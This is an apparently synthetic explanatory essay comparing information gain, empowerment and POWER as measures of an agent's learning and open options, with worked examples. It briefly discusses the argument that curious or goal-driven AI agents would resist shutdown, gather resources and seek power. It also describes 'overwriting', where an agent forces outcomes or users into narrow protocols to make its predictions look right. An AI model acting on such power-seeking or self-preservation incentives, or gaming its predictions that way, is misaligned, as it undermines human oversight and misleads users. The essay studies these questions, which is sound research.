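# Whether maximizing future learning amounts to keeping options open

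## What the question asks and the terms it needs

An agent can aim to learn as much as possible in the time it has left, or it can aim to keep as many options open as possible. Researchers in machine learning, biology and decision theory have defined both aims precisely. The two often look alike in practice, because death or confinement limits both learning and choice, so they can seem to be the same aim.

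Keeping options open supports future learning in some cases and prevents it in others. A geneticist has kept a colony of fruit flies going for decades. She pays the electricity bill, guards against infection and avoids any accident that would close the building, because every later experiment depends on the laboratory still running. These precautions protect both her options and her ability to learn. A paleontologist has the only known bone of an extinct animal. Its growth rings would show the animal's age at death, but they are too fine for a scanner, so he can learn the age only by sawing through the bone, after which nobody can study it whole. As long as he leaves the bone intact, he keeps all his options but does not learn the animal's age.

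The question is whether an agent that aims to learn as much as possible later would rank every pair of choices the same way as an agent that aims to keep as many options open as possible. If learning depends on open options, even a machine with the seemingly harmless aim of curiosity has a motive to stay switched on, gather resources and resist restriction. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines the broader worry that agents with almost any goal will find power useful for reaching it.

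### The loop of action and observation

Maximizing future learning and keeping options open are both aims of something that acts on a world and gets feedback from it. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the agent as the learner and decision maker, and the environment as everything outside it. At each time step, the agent receives a representation of the environment's state and chooses an action, and one step later it is in a new state. In the strict sense, a state includes everything about the past that still affects the future. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

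Their example is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It has two states, high battery and low battery. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go home and recharge. Each can earns a point. Searching finds the most cans but drains the battery, and if the battery dies, the robot loses three points and shuts down until someone rescues it. One policy is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. The dead battery also illustrates lost options, because the robot can't choose any action until it is rescued.

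The can-collecting robot knows its state, but most agents get only partial evidence about theirs, so a more general description fits them better. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a function from the history of its actions and observations to probabilities over its next action. An environment is a function from such a history to probabilities over the next observation. The two definitions are symmetric, and the agent's actions and observations influence each other.

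Sutton and Barto draw the boundary between agent and environment at what the agent can change at will, so a robot's own motors are part of its environment. What the agent knows does not affect this boundary. They point out that a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. The standard framework therefore already allows for complete knowledge with poor control.

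### Belief and information, in bits

An agent's unknowns, written Θ, are the facts about the world that it is uncertain of and could learn. Learning can only be measured relative to a stated Θ. For example, an agent can learn a lot about the animal's age from the saw cut, but nothing about the color of its skin.

The agent assigns a probability to each possible value of Θ. Its probabilities before an observation are its prior, and its probabilities afterwards are its posterior. The agent uses Bayes' rule to get the posterior from the prior, multiplying each prior probability by the probability of the observation if that value were true, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

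Entropy measures how uncertain such a set of probabilities is:

H(Θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ)

Uncertainty is measured in bits. Two equally likely possibilities give one bit, eight give three, and certainty gives zero. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) defines the mutual information between two variables as how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). It is the same in both directions, and it is zero when the variables are independent. If X is Θ and Y is the result of an experiment, the mutual information is the experiment's information gain.

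For example, a pocket holds one fair coin and one with heads on both sides, and someone draws one at random. Θ denotes which coin was drawn. The prior is half and half, so the entropy of Θ is 1 bit. The person then tosses the coin once.

- Heads comes up with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾. The posterior probability of the two-headed coin is then ½ ÷ ¾ = ⅔, and the remaining entropy is 0.918 bits.
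- Tails comes up with probability ¼. The coin must be the fair one, and the remaining entropy is 0.

The average remaining entropy is ¾ × 0.918 + ¼ × 0 = 0.689 bits, so the information gain of one toss is 1 − 0.689 = 0.311 bits. Looking at both faces of the coin would gain the full bit. We use the average because the agent has to decide whether to toss before it knows whether it will get tails, which would remove all the uncertainty, or heads, which would remove very little. A single result can even leave an agent less sure than before, as when a confident doctor receives a test result that does not fit the diagnosis, but the average information gain over all results is never negative.

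One toss is one observation. An agent that plans ahead cares about its future learnability, which is the most information it can expect to gain from its present position within its horizon. The horizon is the number of steps ahead that the agent counts.

An agent's open options are the distinct futures it can still bring about by its own choices. Two ways to measure them are empowerment, the capacity in bits of the channel from an agent's actions to its later observations or states, and POWER, a state's average optimal value over many possible goals. Like information gain, empowerment is built from mutual information, which may be part of why people treat learning and keeping options open as the same aim. But information gain relates observations to the unknown facts, while empowerment relates them to the agent's own actions.

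### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that learning and keeping options open "come to the same thing" might mean that the two quantities are equal (the identity claim). This claim is false. In *Prediction and Empowerment*, Csaky (2026) proves that for any number of bits, there are worlds in which an agent perfectly identifies a hidden fact of that size while its actions change nothing, and other worlds in which an agent has that much control and learns nothing. For example, suppose someone tosses a coin and covers it with a cup. If you can lift the cup but not touch the coin, you gain one bit of information and control nothing. If you can instead set the coin to heads or tails by remote control, but never find out how it fell, you control one bit and learn nothing about the toss.

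Equal amounts of learning also don't necessarily give an agent equal opportunities. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) points out that two tests can have the same information gain while only one affects which goals the agent can achieve. For example, learning which of two keys opens a door provides one bit of information, and so does learning which of two colors the room behind it is, but only the first helps the agent get in. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) treats information gain and empowerment as separate motives and tries adding or multiplying them to make a reward for a single agent, which would make little sense if they were the same quantity.

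Abel and colleagues go further. They define plasticity as an agent's capacity to be shaped by what it observes, and prove that it can be in tension with empowerment. This follows from a conservation law, under which the information that passes between agent and environment divides exactly into influence from observations to actions and influence from actions to observations. When the total is limited, more of one can leave less room for the other. The result is suggestive but doesn't settle whether maximizing future learning amounts to keeping options open, because plasticity counts only the observations that change behavior. An agent that learned a great deal and never acted on it would have zero plasticity.

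The agreement claim is the weaker claim that, in some environments, the same acts are best for both aims. The two quantities need not be equal, because only the order in which they rank the acts matters. Suppose the geneticist has three plans, which score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 for learning and 0.7, 0.4 and 0 for options (the figures are invented). Each plan's two scores differ, but the first plan scores highest on both scales.

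Csaky gives a general guarantee of this kind. Score every available choice on both aims from 0 to 1, and subtract one score from the other. Let Ω be the gap between the largest and smallest of these differences. An agent that picks the best choice for one aim then falls short of the best on the other by at most Ω. For the geneticist every difference is 0.2, so Ω is 0 and she loses nothing by pursuing either aim in place of the other. For the paleontologist, suppose sawing the bone scores 0.9 for learning and 0.3 for options, while storing it scores 0.1 and 0.8. The differences are 0.6 and −0.7, so Ω is 1.3. No loss can exceed 1 on these scales, so a bound of 1.3 guarantees nothing. If he saws, he scores 0.5 lower on options than if he had stored the bone. The two aims may still agree when Ω is large, but the bound doesn't guarantee it. Csaky also warns against the common shortcut of checking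 only that the two scores are close at the choice the agent makes. The difference between them has to stay nearly constant over all the choices, including the ones the agent rejects.

The usefulness claim, the last of the three, is that open options are a means to learning. It bears most directly on the worry about power, and it can be true even where the other two fail. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. A destroyed agent can bring about only one, the distribution that follows from doing nothing. Had it survived, it could presumably still have done nothing, so survival offers every option that destruction does and usually more. The extra options can help an agent that wants to learn, and at worst it does not need them.

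That argument works because one set of possibilities contains the other. Tarsney concedes that few real choices are like this, since most rule out some possibilities that the alternatives leave open. Sawing the bone rules out every future in which it stays whole, but allows futures in which the paleontologist knows the animal's age and can plan his next dig around it. Neither set contains the other, so he can't decide whether to saw from the usefulness claim alone. The claim is also about means, and an agent may have to use up a means to benefit from it, as a traveler has to spend money on a ticket.

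The converse, that learning is a means to options, is a separate claim and also has defenders. Tarsney argues that free information never shrinks what an agent can do, because the agent could always ignore it and act as it would have anyway. *Active Inference* (2026) hypothesizes that exploring raises an agent's empowerment. Both may well be right. But even if learning and options each help an agent get the other, it does not follow that they are the same thing, or that an agent should never give up some of one for the other.

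### Two senses of control

"Control" can mean having choices or actually imposing an outcome, and open options are control in the first sense. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster had a maxim about this, quoted in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014): "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices." In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) see this kind of control in the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the money in a person's bank account, because each widens the range of things the bacterium, chimpanzee or person could do next. They measure it by what an agent's body would allow it to do, regardless of what the agent actually does.

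On this reading, a car with a full tank has more control than a car with an empty one, an example from Abel and colleagues. This is true even when the car is parked and affects nobody. A boulder that rolls down a hill and flattens a hut has no control, despite its large effect, because it has no choices. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) tests the boulder's case in a small simulated world where the agent has only one available action. The world kept changing, but the agent's empowerment was exactly zero whether measured one, two or three steps ahead.

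Political theorists have debated a similar distinction for decades. As *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) recounts, Robert Dahl argued in 1957 that one person's power over another is measured by how far they can change what the other would otherwise do. Forty years later, Philip Pettit argued that people are unfree when someone has the capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that capacity is never used. A machine that collects options and leaves people alone has changed nobody's conduct, but by Pettit's standard the people it could interfere with are already less free.

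Imposing an outcome can also use up choices, as the saw does, and it can take the place of learning. Suppose someone rewards an agent for predicting which face of the coin under the cup will show when the cup comes off. The agent can peek, or, if it has the means, it can turn the coin to heads without looking and correctly predict heads every time. Csaky calls this overwriting, as when a language agent makes a user's answer predictable by forcing the user into a narrow protocol, so that it never has to work out what the user wants. Judged by its predictions, the agent that turned the coin seems to know everything, but if Θ is defined as how the coin originally fell, the agent still has one full bit of uncertainty about it. If nobody looked before the agent turned the coin, that bit may now be impossible to recover.

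## How open options are measured

The simplest way to measure an agent's open options is to count them. Players of board games such as Othello use mobility, the number of different moves a position allows, as a rule of thumb. Klyubin and colleagues set out to generalize mobility to any agent that acts and senses.

Counting moves can overstate how many options are open, because two moves may have the same effect. Suppose a robot stands in a hall between a library and a workshop, and must press one of three buttons at each step. The red button takes it into the library, and the blue and green buttons both take it into the workshop. Once it enters either room, the door locks permanently and the buttons stop working. In the hall, the robot has three moves but can reach only two places. In a locked room, it still has three moves but can only stay where it is.

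It is therefore better to count reachable states than moves. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) describes how to do this over several steps by running through every sequence of actions of the chosen length and counting the different end states. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of steps. An agent with five actions has 3,125 sequences of five steps, even in a ten-by-ten maze with only 100 squares.

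The count is also misleading when actions are unreliable. Suppose each button takes the robot to the wrong room one time in ten. The robot can still end up in either room, so the count is 2. The count stays at 2 even if the buttons fail half the time, when the robot's choice of button has no effect on where it ends up.

### Empowerment

Empowerment deals with unreliable actions by treating the world as a communication channel. Imagine that the robot wants to send itself a message, using only its buttons, and that it reads the message from the room it ends up in. The capacity of a channel is the most information that a sender can reliably get through it per use. In a state s, the agent's empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

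Empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′) = max over p(a) of [H(S′) − H(S′|A)]

A is the agent's action, or a whole sequence of actions, and S′ is the later observation. H(S′) is high when the results are varied, and H(S′|A) is high when knowing the action still leaves the result uncertain. The maximum is over p(a), the probabilities with which the agent could choose its actions. If the robot pressed each button a third of the time, it would enter the workshop two-thirds of the time, and the mutual information would be 0.918 bits. If it pressed red half the time, it would enter each room equally often, and the mutual information would be 1 bit. This is the maximum, so the empowerment of the hall is 1 bit, the same as it would be without the green button.

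In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) prove in *Empowerment*. Each action has exactly one result, so H(S′|A) is zero and empowerment is the maximum of H(S′). This entropy is highest when all reachable results are equally likely, and the agent can make them so by choosing one action for each result and picking among those actions with equal probability. With N reachable results, empowerment is then log₂ N. An agent in a trap can reach only one result, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death.

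Noise lowers empowerment by raising H(S′|A). When the buttons misfire one time in ten, someone who knows which button the robot pressed still has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about where it went, so the hall's empowerment falls to 0.531 bits. When they misfire half the time, empowerment is zero. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of states an agent can bring about. By that measure, a robot whose buttons misfire one time in ten effectively has about 1.4 rooms to choose from.

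One test of the measure used a simulated taxi in a five-by-five grid, where each move had a 20% chance of going in a random direction. Measured over three steps, the taxi's empowerment was highest near the center and lowest in the corners. It also rose near a waiting passenger, because the taxi could pick the passenger up, although nothing in the program marked passengers as important.

The robot's symmetrical buttons make the best probabilities easy to guess. In general, a program has to search for them, usually with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. The algorithm starts with all actions equally likely, then repeatedly raises the probability of those whose results differ most from the average result, until the capacity stops changing.

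Empowerment depends on what the agent can sense as well as what it can do. If the robot's sensors can't distinguish the library from the workshop, its empowerment is 0 bits, even though its choice still determines which room it enters. Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows about its starting point. Suppose there is a second, mirrored hall, where red leads to the workshop and the other buttons lead to the library. A robot that knows which hall it is in has 1 bit of empowerment in either. If it thinks the two halls are equally likely, every button gives it an even chance of either room, and its empowerment is zero. As *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* notes, information about the starting state can raise empowerment but never lower it. This is one precise sense in which learning can give an agent more options.

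### POWER

Neither the count nor empowerment takes account of what the reachable states might be good for. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. A goal in their sense is a reward function R, which assigns a number of points to every state. The optimal value V*(s, γ) is the most points the agent can expect to collect for that goal if it starts in s and plays perfectly. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes a point one step later worth γ times as much as a point now, so it works as a soft horizon. Their measure is:

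POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over goals drawn from a distribution that the user of the formula has to choose. Subtracting R(s) removes the points the agent gets for where it already is, which it can't control. The factor in front turns a total into an average per step. Without it, the value would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

A common choice is to draw the points for each state independently and at random between 0 and 1. A robot locked in the library collects the library's points at every step, and these average 1/2, so the POWER of the trap is 1/2. In the hall, the robot can go to whichever room has more points. The larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so the POWER of the hall is 2/3. A third room would raise it to 3/4, and a fourth to 4/5, so each extra room adds less than the one before. With two rooms and buttons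 that misfire one time in ten, the robot gets the better room nine times out of ten and the worse one otherwise, which lowers the hall's POWER to 0.633.

| Position | Actions | Reachable states | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, reliable buttons | 3 | 2 | 1 bit | 0.667 |
| Hall, buttons misfire 1 time in 10 | 3 | 2 | 0.531 bits | 0.633 |
| Hall, buttons misfire half the time | 3 | 2 | 0 bits | 0.5 |
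| Locked room | 3 | 1 | 0 bits | 0.5 |

Empowerment and POWER put these four positions in the same order, but they can disagree about others, such as a hall with three rooms and a button for each. Each button works 85% of the time and otherwise sends the robot to one of the other two rooms at random. This hall has less empowerment than one with two reliable buttons (0.83 bits against 1 bit) but more POWER (0.694 against 0.667). A robot that doesn't yet know its goal does better on average with an 85% chance of reaching the best of three rooms than with a certain choice between two. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of reversal. It proves that in worlds with finitely many states, empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward over random goals but doesn't rank positions by that reward. The guarantee fails when states are continuous, because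 an agent may have a dial with any number of distinguishable settings, all so close together that no smooth goal makes one much better than another.

POWER has a weakness too, because it depends on the distribution of goals. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal is to be in a dead end, the dead end has the highest possible POWER. In response, they prove that when one state's options include a copy of another's, the first state has at least as much POWER under most distributions. This result helps support the wider argument that agents with most goals tend to seek power.

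POWER also assumes that the agent acts optimally. Some sequence of movements would lead you to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues suggest replacing the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows. They describe a world with five final states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. If each final state is worth a random number of points between 0 and 1, the agent's average score rises as it learns about the world, from 1/2 when it knows nothing and acts at random, to 3/4 once it has found the three easy states, to 5/6 if it finds all five.

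### Control over whole journeys

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues argue that empowerment misjudges how present choices affect later ones. They object that the user must choose the number of steps arbitrarily. In one of their small worlds, a state's empowerment depends on whether that number is odd or even, so it never settles on a long-run value. In another example, two states have equal empowerment for every number of steps, although one gives the agent more control over its path.

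For example, suppose a traveler stops in one of two towns at noon and one of two others in the evening. On one bus network, each noon town has buses to both evening towns. On another, each noon town has a bus to only one evening town, and the two buses go to different towns. On either network she can reach two places at noon and two in the evening, so her empowerment is 1 bit at either horizon. But the first network allows four journeys and the second only two. If she gives every town a random score between 0 and 1 and takes the journey with the highest total, that total averages 1.33 on the first network and 1.23 on the second.

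This objection seems right, but it applies to measuring only the end state, and Turner and colleagues accept that empowerment could be adjusted. The obvious adjustment is to measure the capacity from actions to the whole sequence of states. *The Journey is the Reward* (2019) does this, so two routes to the same place count as different options. The traveler then correctly has 2 bits on the first network and 1 on the second.

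An agent's control may also come from a combination of actions. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives a two-step example based on XOR, which returns 1 if two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The agent first chooses 0 or 1 and sees 0 either way. It then chooses again and sees the XOR of its two choices.

The first action has no visible effect on the next observation, so it carries 0 bits. If the agent chose the first action by tossing a coin and has since forgotten the result, the second action also carries 0 bits, because either choice produces a 1 half the time. The single steps therefore add up to zero. But an agent that chooses both actions together can produce a 0 or a 1 at will. This gives it 1 bit of two-step empowerment, because the four possible pairs of actions lead to only two results. Klyubin and colleagues' definition covers this case, since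 it allows A to be a sequence of any length, so the error comes from using one-step empowerment as a shortcut.

Their formula assumes that the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without reacting to what happens. Engineers call this open-loop control, as opposed to closed-loop control, in which the agent adjusts its actions along the way. In 2013, Salge and colleagues expected the difference to be small in most cases, but *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) describes a noisy grid world where it is large. The longer an agent in the center followed a fixed plan, the more likely the world was to reset it, so open-loop empowerment was highest in a corridor in the corner. An agent guided by that measure would have headed for the corridor, even though it had more options in the center when it could react to each state.

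Closed-loop empowerment needs a different formula, because an agent that reacts to the world also carries information about it. Belikov imagines a dealer who lays out random cards while a robot waves left for red and right for black. After ten cards, anyone can work out all ten waves by looking at the table. The waves and the cards share 10 bits of mutual information, although the robot has influenced nothing. Philippe Capdepuy's repair, which *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) sets beside the original definition, uses directed information instead:

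I(A₁…Aₙ → O₁…Oₙ) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

At each step i, this counts only what the actions so far reveal about the new observation Oᵢ that the earlier observations did not. The robot's waves reveal nothing about the next card, so the total is 0 bits. Abel and colleagues extend this version to any stretch of the agent's life.

### Options that nobody uses

Even with these repairs, a position can score highly for useless control. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, use a closed-loop measure over whole trajectories. They imagine a person with one of four possible goals and three steps to reach it, and a robot that decides which controls work. If the robot turns on seven switches unrelated to any of the goals, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8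 × 8 × 8 = 512 trajectories, or 9 bits. If it instead turns on the controls that lead to the goals, the person can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or reach none, which gives 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would therefore turn on the unrelated switches.

A measure based on goals avoids this mistake only if the list of goals is right. If the goals gave random points to every arrangement of the switches, the board would score well on POWER too. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared empowerment with a measure of how well an agent can attain its goals, in 1,000 random worlds where every outcome was a possible goal. The two measures ranked about four out of five pairs of states the same way, so they are related, but one is a poor substitute for the other when the choice matters.

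All three measures score a position, regardless of what the agent does next. The probabilities p(a) that maximize empowerment are used to score the state, and a real agent may never act on them. Ji and colleagues compare a hiker who stays on a peak, where many trails begin, with one who sets off down a trail. The first hiker has what they call potential empowerment, and the second exercises what they call effective empowerment. If the robot in the hall had a fourth button that let it stay put, and it always moved to the state with the most empowerment, it would press that button forever, because it would have 0 bits of empowerment in either room.

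The measures also don't depend on whether the agent has anything left to learn. Salge and colleagues say that empowerment is not designed for exploration, and that a position with high empowerment is satisfactory by this measure even if the agent knows little about its environment. One robot in the hall may have a complete inventory of both rooms, while another knows only which button leads where. Both have 1 bit of empowerment, but only the second could learn anything by entering a room.

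## How future learning is measured

To measure how much the robot without an inventory could learn, we have to state what it doesn't know. Suppose a map is equally likely to be on any of the library's eight shelves, and the workshop lamp is equally likely to be on or off. Let Θ be the position of the map and the state of the lamp. This robot then starts with 3 + 1 = 4 bits of uncertainty about Θ, and the robot with the inventory starts with none.

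### One observation

So far, information gain has meant an average fall in entropy. For a single result, a fall in entropy can be a misleading measure. Suppose a doctor is 90% sure of a diagnosis, and a surprising test result leaves her only 50% sure. Her entropy rises from 0.469 bits to 1 bit, as if she had lost information, although the test has taught her something. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, instead measure how far the posterior has moved from the prior, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

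D(posterior ‖ prior) = Σ p(θ|o) log₂ [p(θ|o) / p(θ)]

Here o is the observation. The divergence is zero if the observation changes no probabilities, and positive otherwise. For the doctor's test result, the divergence is 0.737 bits.

The two measures agree on average. For the coin from the pocket, which is either fair or two-headed, heads gives a divergence of 0.082 bits and tails a divergence of 1 bit. The average is ¾ × 0.082 + ¼ × 1 = 0.311 bits, which equals the average fall in entropy. Sun and colleagues show that this holds in general, because the expected divergence equals the mutual information I(O; Θ) between the observation and the unknowns. An agent can therefore use either measure to choose an action.

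### A whole horizon

Future learnability applies the same measure to everything the agent might observe up to its horizon:

L(h, m) = max over π of I(Θ; O₁…Oₘ | h)

Here h is the agent's history so far, m is the horizon and π is a policy. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) scores a knowledge-seeking agent's plans by the same quantity, the mutual information between future observations and Θ.

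Like empowerment, future learnability is a property of a channel, but here the agent is only the receiver. The agent can't choose the message, Θ, but its policy determines which channel it receives it through.

Sun and colleagues show how to calculate this value one step at a time:

L(h, m) = max over a of [g(a|h) + expected L(hao, m − 1)]

The first term, g(a|h), is the information gain of the next action a. The second is the future learnability of the resulting position, averaged over the possible observations o, with L(h, 0) = 0. The agent therefore has to weigh what it would learn from an action now against what it could still learn afterwards.

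The robot is in the hall and sees a room's contents as soon as it enters. Entering the library gains 3 bits, but the door then locks and the robot never sees the lamp, so the second term is zero. Entering the workshop gains only 1 bit. The hall's future learnability is therefore 3 bits of the 4 the robot doesn't know. If the doors stayed open, the robot could visit the library, return to the hall and visit the workshop, learning all 4 bits in three steps. Being able to leave therefore lets this robot learn one more bit if its horizon is at least three steps, but adds nothing if the horizon is one step or the robot already has the inventory.

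### Why the steps add up, and to how much

The calculation works because of the chain rule for mutual information:

I(Θ; O₁…Oₘ) = I(Θ; O₁) + I(Θ; O₂ | O₁) + … + I(Θ; Oₘ | O₁…Oₘ₋₁)

Each term counts only the information an observation adds to the earlier ones. The first toss of the coin from the pocket adds 0.311 bits. If it lands tails, the coin must be fair, so a second toss adds nothing. If it lands heads, a second toss adds 0.317 bits. Since heads comes up three times in four, the expected gain from the second toss, calculated before the first, is 0.238 bits. The expected total for the two tosses is 0.549 bits.

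Sun and colleagues warn that the steps add up only in expectation. Suppose a second test makes the doctor 90% sure again. The two divergences are 0.737 and 0.531 bits, a total of 1.268 bits, but her beliefs are back where they started, so the divergence between her first and last beliefs is zero. Sun and colleagues saw the same effect when they drew 1,000 samples from a distribution with three outcomes. The sum of the one-step divergences rose steadily, while the divergence from the original prior went up and down. An agent can therefore add up expected information gains when it plans, but the sum of the divergences it has experienced doesn't measure how much it has learned.

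The expected total has a ceiling:

I(Θ; O₁…Oₘ) = H(Θ) − H(Θ | O₁…Oₘ) ≤ H(Θ)

The remaining entropy can't be negative, so an agent can't expect to learn more than it was uncertain of at the start. Ten tosses of the coin from the pocket give 0.994 bits on average, and no number of tosses can give more than 1. An observation with k possible values also can't carry more than log₂ k bits, so a robot whose only sensor is a light that shows red or green learns at most one bit per step.

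Open options have no such limit over time. A robot that could return to the hall would have 1 bit of empowerment there on every visit, no matter how often it had used its options there. But when Θ is fixed, each bit an agent expects to gain leaves, on average, one bit less to learn later.

### Knowledge-seeking agents and noise

What would an agent do if learning were its only goal? Orseau (2011) proposed such an agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*. It needs no teacher to give it rewards, because its goal is to explore its world completely. It is Bayesian, so it starts with a list of possible environments and gives each environment ν a weight w(ν), the probability that ν is the true one. It then predicts each observation e by averaging over the list:

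ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e)

Aslanides's thesis *AIXIJS* (2016) describes two versions of Orseau's agent, both of which prefer observations they thought unlikely. If ξ(e) is the probability the agent gave to an observation e, the Shannon version scores the observation as −log₂ ξ(e) and the Square version as −ξ(e). The Shannon version's expected score is the entropy of the next observation, so researchers call both versions entropy-seeking.

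The idea is that an observation the agent couldn't predict must have taught it something. This is right if the world is deterministic, because the agent can then fail to predict a result only if it doesn't know which environment it is in. It is wrong if the world is random. Suppose the agent can toss either the coin from the pocket or another coin that it knows to be fair. The entropy of a toss has two parts:

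H(O) = I(O; Θ) + H(O | Θ)

The first part is information gain, and the second is noise, the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew Θ.

| Coin | Entropy of the next toss | Information gain | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be two-headed | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Drawn from the pocket | 0.811 bits | 0.311 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Known to be fair | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The Shannon agent chooses the coin that it knows to be fair, because its expected score is 1 for that coin and 0.811 for the other. It makes the same choice at every step, so it never finds out which coin came from the pocket. The Square agent makes the same mistake, because its expected score is −0.5 for the fair coin and −0.625 for the other.

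Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, corrected this by scoring information gain instead. Their agent, KL-KSA, maximizes the expected divergence between its posterior and its prior over environments. It tosses the coin from the pocket until tails comes up, after which neither coin gives it any more information. Orseau and colleagues prove that KL-KSA does not count noise as information, that it learns to predict the results even of actions it doesn't take, and that it avoids inescapable traps. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, define both kinds of agent for a finite lifetime. Their information-seeking value is future learnability with Θ as the identity of the environment.

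Aslanides tested the three agents in a ten-by-ten maze. A square next to the start showed a random symbol at every step, drawn from a set so large that each symbol was very unlikely. Both entropy-seeking agents stopped there to watch the symbols, while KL-KSA ignored them and explored the maze. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) notes that the agents differ only in their utility functions, so these account for the difference in behavior.

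### When there is no end to what can be learned

The ceiling H(Θ) is useful only if it is finite. Suppose a coin may be bent, so that its probability of heads could be any number between 0 and 1, all equally likely. This number has infinitely many digits, so an agent would need infinitely many bits to know it exactly. Sun and colleagues use this example to show that expected information gain grows with the logarithm of the number of tosses, without limit. The expected gain is about 2.7 bits after a hundred tosses and about 6 bits after ten thousand. Each doubling of the number of tosses adds about half a bit, so later tosses teach the agent less than earlier ones.

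An agent with an endless life cannot rank some of its choices by total future learning. It could start tossing a coin today or wait a century first, and the total would be infinite either way. One solution is to give the agent a fixed lifetime, so that at each step it maximizes what it can learn in the steps it has left.

Another approach is to discount later gains by a factor γ per step, as POWER does with points. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a 1 − γ chance at each step that something forces the agent to leave. Discounting makes the bent coin's total finite, but they construct a case in which it fails. An agent faces an endless row of slot machines, where the nth machine has n possible outcomes and its first pull yields roughly log n bits. If new machines become available fast enough, the largest available gain grows faster than any fixed discount shrinks it, and the total is again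 infinite. This case requires observations with ever more possible values. An agent whose sensors can register only k different values gains at most log₂ k bits per step, so its discounted total can't exceed log₂ k ÷ (1 − γ).

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, change the prior instead. Their agent, Inq, considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives each a prior probability proportional to 2 to the power −K(1 + ε). K is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, and ε is a small positive number that keeps the prior's entropy finite.

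Inq pursues reward but sometimes follows what Cohen and colleagues call an expedition, a plan of any length that maximizes information gain. The more it expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take the next step, up to a cap. They prove that the probability of exploring falls to zero over time without outside intervention, because a prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount to learn.

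### Fixed laws and changing situations

Whether an agent runs out of things to learn also depends on whether Θ changes. Little and Sommer (2011), in *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration*, study agents that learn fixed laws. One of their worlds is a maze of 36 rooms with four moves in each, and the moves are unreliable. The agent always sees which room it is in, but it has to learn the probabilities of where each move leads from each room, which makes 144 distributions. Little and Sommer measure the agent's ignorance as the sum of the divergences between the true distributions and its estimates, so the measure is zero once every estimate is right.

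This kind of learning is model information gain. It can run out completely, as it did for KL-KSA in another of Aslanides's mazes. One square held a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time, and the only unknown was which square. Once the agent found the dispenser, every action had zero value to it, and it wandered at random.

State information gain is what an agent learns about the present condition of something that changes. Suppose there is a 10% chance each hour that somebody flips the workshop lamp's switch. The robot knows this and has just seen that the lamp is on. Looking again immediately would gain nothing. Looking after one hour gains 0.469 bits, after two hours 0.680 bits, and after a very long wait almost a full bit. If the robot looks every hour, it gains 0.469 bits each time for as long as it keeps looking.

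This doesn't exceed the ceiling, because H(Θ) grows with the horizon if Θ is the state of the lamp at every hour up to the horizon. The lamp has only one bit of uncertainty at any moment, but new uncertainty keeps arising. An agent therefore always has a use for its sensors when it is tracking a changing situation, though it may eventually have no use for them if it is learning fixed laws.

The distinction also affects what counts as noise. KL-KSA would gain nothing from watching the lamp once it knew how often the switch flips, because further flips would be noise to it, but the same flips are information to the robot that tracks the lamp. Measuring information gain therefore protects an agent from noise only if someone has left the noise out of Θ. If Θ includes the present state of everything, it includes the static on an untuned television, and an agent that maximizes state information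 gain will watch the television just as an entropy-seeking agent would.

### Prediction error and novelty

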